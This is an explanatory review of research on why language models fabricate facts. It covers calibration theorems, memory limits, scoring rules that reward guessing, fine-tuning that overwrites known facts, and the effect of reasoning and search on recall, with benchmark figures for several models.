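*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines how this behaviour develops in small transformers trained on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birthplace, birth date, university, degree subject, employer and home city, all drawn at random, in sentences such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." The tests used sentence forms that the model had never seen for that person, so memorizing whole sentences wasn't enough.

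The training loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. There were 200 universities, so a model that has learned the list but nothing about the person does best by giving each one a probability of 0.5%, for a loss of $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. A model with a lower average loss has learned something about individual people, and one with a higher average loss is giving high probability to wrong answers.

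The models quickly learned which answers occur for each relation, and their loss fell to the level achievable with that knowledge alone. It stayed there for a long time before they began to learn which answer belongs to which person. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Nichani and colleagues had predicted such a stage in theory.

During the plateau, the models learned to attend to the right words. Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch but made it use the attention weights of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Attention weights from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the models attended mainly to the words that express the relation and neglected the name.

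The researchers also tested the models on 16,000 people who didn't appear in the training data. Shortly after the plateau, the loss for these strangers rose above the baseline. If a model gives 50% probability to one arbitrary university and divides the rest evenly among the others, its average loss rises from 5.3 to about 6.0. Confident wrong answers about strangers appeared at almost the same time as knowledge of the people in the training data. The models were less confident about strangers than about people they had learned, so their confidence still partly distinguished the two groups.

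Nobody has shown which people in the training data influence a model's answers about someone who isn't in it, but people with similar names plausibly do. The data set had only 1,000 surnames, so a new person shared a surname with about 64 people in the training data. The biographies also contained no statements that something was unknown, so the models had no opportunity to learn to decline to answer.

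Because the people are invented, researchers can vary how often each one appears while keeping the facts otherwise alike. In one experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the others. The model learned the attributes of these 8,000 but was right only about half the time about the rest, so repetition must have caused the difference in accuracy.

### Facts seen only once

Zucchet and colleagues' models were overconfident about people who were not in their training data. But *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that even a model with well-calibrated probabilities will make false statements. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Similarly, a calibrated language model generates groups of statements about as often as they occur in real text.

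Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all of them true, and 200 of these birthdays appear only once. The argument then has three steps:

1. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of facts seen exactly once is close to the probability that the next fact from the same source will be new. About 20% of further birthday statements would therefore concern birthdays that aren't in the training text.
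2. A calibrated model has to reserve about 20% of its probability for such new statements.
3. The training text gives no clue as to which new statements are true. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible birthdays are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

For $n$ training statements, this gives

$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{n} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

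The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as the ratio of false statements to true ones rises. The model may well remember the facts it saw once, but their number matters because it indicates how many facts the model has never seen.

Pretraining tends to make models calibrated. If a model gave some group of statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling that probability would lower its training loss, so further training should correct the error.

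Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to questions, to "I don't know" as a possible reply, and to other kinds of error. They turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. They test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If there are $|V|$ valid and $|E|$ false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, then

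$$\text{error rate of the model} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{error rate of the classifier} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

When facts follow no pattern, the classifier can be wrong almost half the time, and the lower bound on the model's error rate then approaches 100%. The result doesn't depend on the transformer's design or on predicting one word at a time.

In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the fabrication rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its fabrications. *Innovation* (2026) derives further lower bounds that complement the original result.

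The theorem doesn't cover every kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala point out that published articles usually appear in several places in text, so statistics alone don't lead a model to invent references. Something else therefore probably caused Claude 3.5 Haiku to credit Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. The theorem also doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates, but it isn't calibrated in this sense.

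### Tests that reward guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to decline when it would otherwise guess, but it doesn't always succeed. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes guessing to the way developers evaluate models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while declining to answer always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guidelines, "I don't know" could still rank below an answer with fabricated details.

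Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how confident a model has to be before it answers. If the required confidence is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > t$$

With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, answering scores $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$ points on average, so the model should decline. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

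*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models with a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

It is less clear that test scores are the reason current models guess. Kalai and colleagues show how popular tests award points, but not how much those tests influence the training of any particular model. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, post-training clearly made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to refuse questions about invented subjects. Test scores may still discourage developers from training models to refuse more often.

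### Limited memory and strong associations

The minimum fabrication rate in Kalai and Vempala's theorem comes from facts the model has never seen. A model could avoid this minimum by declining every question about such facts. Guo and Li argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that errors would remain even then, because a model with limited memory can't tell exactly which facts it has seen.

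They consider a very large set of plausible claims, a few of which are facts that the model has to memorize. Every other claim counts as false. Their theorem says how much memory the model needs to separate the facts from the rest:

1. The facts are random, so there is no pattern to learn. A model can recognize a fact only if it has stored information about it.
2. Suppose the model accepts all $n$ facts and also a fraction $q$ of the false claims. A random set containing a fraction $q$ of all claims would include all $n$ facts with a probability of about $q^n$.
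3. We would therefore have to search through about $1/q^n$ random sets to find a suitable one. Recording which set we chose takes $\log_2(1/q^n)$ bits, or

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q} \text{ bits per fact}$$

4. When facts are rare among plausible claims, no method of storage needs less memory than this. Each additional bit per fact halves the fraction of false claims that the model accepts.

If a model uses 5 bits per fact to store 1,000 facts among a billion plausible claims, it accepts 1 in 32 false claims, or about 31 million. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts 1 in 1,024, or nearly a million. An exact list of the facts would take about 21 bits per fact, and more if there were more plausible claims.

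Now suppose a model considers all 365 possible birthdays for someone it has never read about. If it accepts each false claim with a probability of 1 in 1,024, it has a 30% chance of accepting at least one. If the probability is 1 in 32, it is practically certain to accept at least one.

Guo and Li prove that the best strategy for a model with too little memory, trained with log loss, is to assign the same high confidence to all facts and a fraction $q$ of false claims, and zero confidence to the other false claims. This uses the model's memory better than storing only some facts or assigning moderate confidence to everything.

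This penalty heavily punishes forgetting, because assigning zero confidence to a fact gives an infinite loss. If a model accepts 1 in 32 false claims with 90% confidence, its average loss per false claim rises by only about 0.07. No confidence threshold can then remove those claims without also removing the facts. A detector would need other information, such as the model's hidden states.

To test the theorem, Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to distinguish 15,145 random strings of 15 letters from all other such strings. In a model with one parameter per string, most false strings received low confidence, but some received as much as the memorized ones. Separating the two groups required about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum. When they increased the penalty for missing a memorized string, the model also accepted many more false ones.

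Starting from a pretrained model made little difference. Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the codes that identify books. Memory use was 14% to 22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between the two.

The theorem predicts that a model with limited memory will recognize its facts and also accept some false claims, which is compatible with the finding that GPT-5 stores nearly all Wikipedia facts. But Guo and Li's models judged claims that someone else had written, and their training included examples labelled as false. A chatbot has to produce an answer itself, and most of its training text doesn't label falsehoods.

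Limited memory also doesn't explain why models fabricate more about some relations than others. If a model accepted 1 in 1,024 false claims for every relation, it would accept a false birthday for 30% of strangers, but a false sport for only 0.5% if there were five sports to choose from. Relations with more possible answers would therefore produce more fabrications, which is roughly the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found.

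Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, raise a different objection to explanations based on missing knowledge, arguing that a model may know the relevant facts but follow a more common association. In one example, the model must choose which physicist, Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi, did *not* formulate the theory of special relativity. Einstein's name appears with that theory so often in text that the model may choose him despite the "not".

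The test of this used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists and covered GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models in eight configurations. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the decisive facts separately. But the models had to choose one of two names, so the test doesn't show whether they would have declined if allowed to. It also used scientists with strong associations, so its results apply more to cases like Obama and Chicago than to people the model has never encountered.

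### Teaching a model new facts

Developers might hope to reduce guessing by training a finished model on the facts it lacks. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that this can backfire. When they fine-tuned models on facts the models didn't know, the models began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. (Studies of fine-tuning count these errors as hallucinations, although the model did know the fact at first.)

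Zucchet and colleagues saw the same thing with their invented people. Fine-tuning on new people destroyed much of what the models knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, long before the models had learned much about the new ones. The models' attention weights barely changed, which suggests that the damage was in the MLP layers. A small MLP without attention behaved the same way. Fine-tuning on rare people from the original data was harmless, and in one test it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

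Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment to find the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could reliably answer and 8,000 it never answered correctly. They then tested it on other questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. The table shows the results at the end of training.

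| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, without new facts | – | 95.8% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | over 93% | about 91% |

Fine-tuning by itself did little harm, since the model kept 95.8% of the known facts when there were no new ones to learn. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned almost no new ones.

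To see why new facts displace old ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million new facts lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic, but codes never lowered it by more than 4 points. If the model had run out of space, the codes should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

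The damage also increased gradually with similarity. The researchers replaced one or two tokens of each realistic name with fragments of code and, before fine-tuning, measured how similar the resulting hidden states were to those of real cities. Each version of the experiment used 10,000 new facts.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
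| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

An associative memory explains this pattern. Write $k$ for the vector that represents a place and $u$ for the vector of a country. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the memory matrix by approximately

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

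where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar u$ is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The change in Greece's score for Milan is then

$$u_{\text{Greece}}^{\top}\,\Delta W\,k_{\text{Milan}} = \eta\;u_{\text{Greece}}\cdot(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\;(k_{\text{Bergadena}}\cdot k_{\text{Milan}})$$

The more similar the two places' vectors are, the more the model moves towards placing Milan in Greece. A fact that the model scores well above the alternatives can withstand more of these changes.

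Kaplan and colleagues' remedy, self-distillation, keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy. They first train the model for one pass on facts it already knows and save a frozen copy. During further training, they add a penalty for differences between the model's next-token probabilities and the copy's. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2. A penalty on changes to the weights didn't have this effect.

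The remedy also worked in fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with normal fine-tuning, 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points when only the attention layers were trained. Training only the attention layers made the model somewhat less helpful, as measured by how often an automatic judge preferred its replies, but self-distillation did not.

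Kaplan and colleagues also considered a behavioural explanation, that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question and so teaches it to answer even when it lacks the knowledge. The version with harmless codes is strong evidence that this didn't cause the lost facts, because the model had to learn just as many unknown answers there. But the tests covered only facts the model had known before, so they don't show whether the same fine-tuning makes a model more likely to invent a profession for Busu Bobaka. To find out, researchers would have to count how often the model refuses to answer questions about invented names before and after training.

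## Do larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce fabrication?

Most experiments on hidden states used models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are closed, so outsiders can usually test only their answers. These models also tend to write out reasoning before they reply, which most of the smaller models didn't do.

### Knowing more and guessing less

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 open questions, which models answer without tools such as web search. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model:

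- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions answered correctly.
- **The net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A refusal counts as zero, which matches the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a required confidence of 50%.
- **The hallucination rate** is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers.

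Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Given the 12-point difference, it must have answered 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 9%. The table compares it with its predecessor, which Artificial Analysis tested on an earlier version of the questions, and with a hypothetical small model.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
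|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Small model (invented) | 10% | 7% | 83% | 3 | 8% |

Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1. It got more questions right and didn't decline more often. The change of questions probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version. However, another model may have given some of the answers, because Anthropic's safeguards can pass a question on. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the original Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in its place.

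The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered a third of the questions it now declines or only partly answers, its rate would rise from 57% to 67%, because the same 12 wrong answers would be divided by 18 instead of 21.

Other current models show that how much a model knows and how often it guesses can vary separately. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, with a hallucination rate of 59%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4%, so a leading model can decline nearly every question it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the next lowest rate, at 8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when it was uncertain.

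Still, models have improved quickly overall. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero.

Comparing models from one family shows the effect of size more clearly. Calderon and colleagues tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3. The share of Wikipedia facts that the model had failed to store fell from 85% in the smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, to 23% in the largest, with 27 billion. But as the models grew, more of their errors concerned facts they had stored but couldn't recall. Such facts peaked at 40% of all those tested.

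### The mother of the wife of X

Reasoning in text is useful when an answer depends on several facts. Ravfogel and colleagues extend their theory of geometric storage to chains of facts. Suppose Adam's wife is Beth and Beth's mother is Clara. The "wife" block of Adam's vector contains the code for Beth, but Clara's code is in Beth's vector, so a model can't identify Adam's wife's mother from Adam's vector alone.

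A model that has to answer immediately can find the mother of Adam's wife in two ways. Its MLP layers can work as a lookup table, with one layer turning "Adam, wife" into Beth and the next turning "Beth, mother" into Clara. The table needs an entry for every pair of subject and relation. Alternatively, Adam's vector can already hold the answers to all two-step questions about him. With 16 relations, that takes $16^2 = 256$ blocks, and three-step questions would take 4,096.

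A model that writes down intermediate answers needs neither:

1. It selects the "wife" block of Adam's vector and writes "Beth".
2. "Beth" is now part of the text, so the next run starts by looking up her row in the embedding table. This makes her facts available.
3. The model selects the "mother" block of her vector and writes "Clara".

Each step is a single lookup, and the same small network can do every step. For $N$ subjects, $R$ relations and $k$ steps, the designs compare as follows. The numbers are for 4,096 people, 16 relations and two steps, and leave out constant factors.

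| Design | Layers | Size of a vector | Width of the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | $k$ = 2 | $k + \log N + \log R$ = 18 | $NR$ = 65,536 |
| Answers stored in advance | $k$ = 2 | $R^k\log N + k$ = 3,074 | $R^k\log N$ = 3,072 |
| Intermediate answers written out | 1 | $R\log N + k$ = 194 | $R\log N$ = 192 |

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a transformer that answers immediately can't fully avoid this trade-off. Because the facts are random, they can't be compressed, so any information that doesn't fit in the vectors has to be stored in the weights. Their lower bound on weight storage is close to what the two designs at the extremes use, but it is loose for vectors of intermediate size.

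Written steps can also pass on errors. If the model mistakenly writes that Adam's wife is Dora, the last step will correctly retrieve Dora's mother, and the answer will be wrong.

### Reasoning about a single fact

The theorem doesn't explain why reasoning would help with a question that needs only one fact, such as what year someone entered a hall of fame. Yet *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning does help with such questions. The study tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing their stored knowledge. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of which need only a single step, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions covering four relations with many possible answers.

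They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model and data set, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Reasoning therefore produces correct answers that the model would otherwise hardly ever give, rather than only making likely answers a little likelier. Multi-step questions didn't benefit more than the others, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

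To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. The first three rows of the table show how often a single answer was right.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
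| Only reasoning that states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only reasoning whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Filler provided most of the gain for a single answer. Every additional token gives the model another pass through its layers, which it can apparently use to search for the fact. Some of the gain could come from the reasoning mode itself, if the model was trained more in that mode. But repeating the filler sentence helped more than writing it once, so length matters too. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified declined beyond 2,048 tokens of filler, however.

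When the researchers counted the best of many attempts, filler never did as well as real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must also help. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but found the right one, Birendra, when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model now named Birendra, while filler of the same length led it to name an earlier king. Across both data sets, facts helped considerably more than filler.

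This effect, which they call factual priming, is compatible with the three-step account of recall. A name the model has written goes through enrichment like any other name, so attention heads at later positions can read its attributes. But the experiments didn't include any analysis of hidden states.

Models don't always reason as well as they could when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that four reasoning models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers improved their recall further.

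### Stored facts and missing facts

Calderon and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. They answered correctly for at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored, and some of those answers may be inferences or educated guesses.

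Reasoning helped most with the kinds of facts that models recalled worst. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. GPT-5 did 9 points worse on reversed questions than on direct ones without reasoning, but only 2 points worse with it. Even without reasoning, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. The reversal curse in large models therefore seems to be at least partly a failure to retrieve a stored link.

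Even with reasoning, the strongest models still failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts. More reasoning may not help much once a model already reasons a lot. When Artificial Analysis raised Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from "high" to the maximum, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and wrong answers fell from 13% to 12%.

It is less clear whether reasoning makes a model more willing to decline. Calderon and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether it increases or reduces fabrication. Gekhman and colleagues counted only correct answers, and Calderon and colleagues left refusals out of their recall scores. Both used only real subjects. For an invented person like Busu Bobaka, any "related facts" a model wrote down would themselves be fabricated.

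### When the reasoning contains a fabrication

Gekhman and colleagues examined whether final answers are less accurate when an intermediate fact is false. They generated 100 pieces of reasoning per question with Gemini-2.5-Flash and had the same model check every stated fact with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all intermediate facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

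Much of this difference could arise because hard questions cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer. The researchers therefore compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question. They fitted a line that predicts a question's success rate when the reasoning contains false facts from its success rate when it doesn't. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which they interpret as a harmful effect of false facts. But chance variation alone can push such a slope below 1, and some questions had as few as ten pieces of reasoning of one kind. The effect may therefore be smaller than the slopes indicate.

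The comparison also shows only a correlation, because the researchers didn't insert false facts into otherwise correct reasoning. Keeping only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3% (last row of the table above), but this filter relies on web search to check the facts.

### What web search changes

Search puts the missing fact into the prompt, where attention heads can copy it, so the model no longer has to find it in its weights. The difference can be large. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered fewer than a third of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly from memory. When it used search to check individual facts, its verdicts were almost always right in a small sample that people reviewed, excluding facts on which it gave no verdict.

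A model that doesn't search, or finds nothing about the person, still has to answer from its weights or decline. A model that decides when to search also has to detect that it lacks the fact, and a familiar name could cause errors here too. Calderon and colleagues make a similar point about deciding when to reason. They also argue that stored knowledge remains important because it makes answers faster and more fluent and lets a model combine facts from different contexts.

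### Which findings hold in large models?

Some patterns in the answers of small models also appear in the largest ones. One is that models can judge some facts that they can't state. Davidson and colleagues also looked for this gap in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor judge facts with little coverage in text. They could judge facts with more coverage, and could both judge and state those with the most. They never managed both for lottery numbers, which get the least lasting coverage.

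There is less evidence about the mechanisms. The table shows where researchers have tested some of the main findings.

| Finding | Tested in | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several relations draw on one representation of the subject | Claude | Intervention |
| Recognizing a name suppresses a default refusal | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Intervention |
| Models fabricate more about linear relations | Models with 7 to 123 billion parameters | Correlation |
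| Subject representations contain the objects in linear form | Models with up to 14 billion parameters | Correlation |
| The MLP only selects an object from the subject's vector | One-layer transformers | Intervention |
| Edits computed from an LRE change the answer | GPT-J and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters | Intervention |
| Errors that draw on the subject look like correct recall | Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Intervention and correlation |

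Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, and its study of Haiku traced only a few examples. Gemini 4 would be an informative model to trace because of its low hallucination rate. Its refusal mechanism must either be more sensitive to missing facts than Haiku's or require much more confidence before the model answers, and outsiders can't tell which from the hallucination rate alone.
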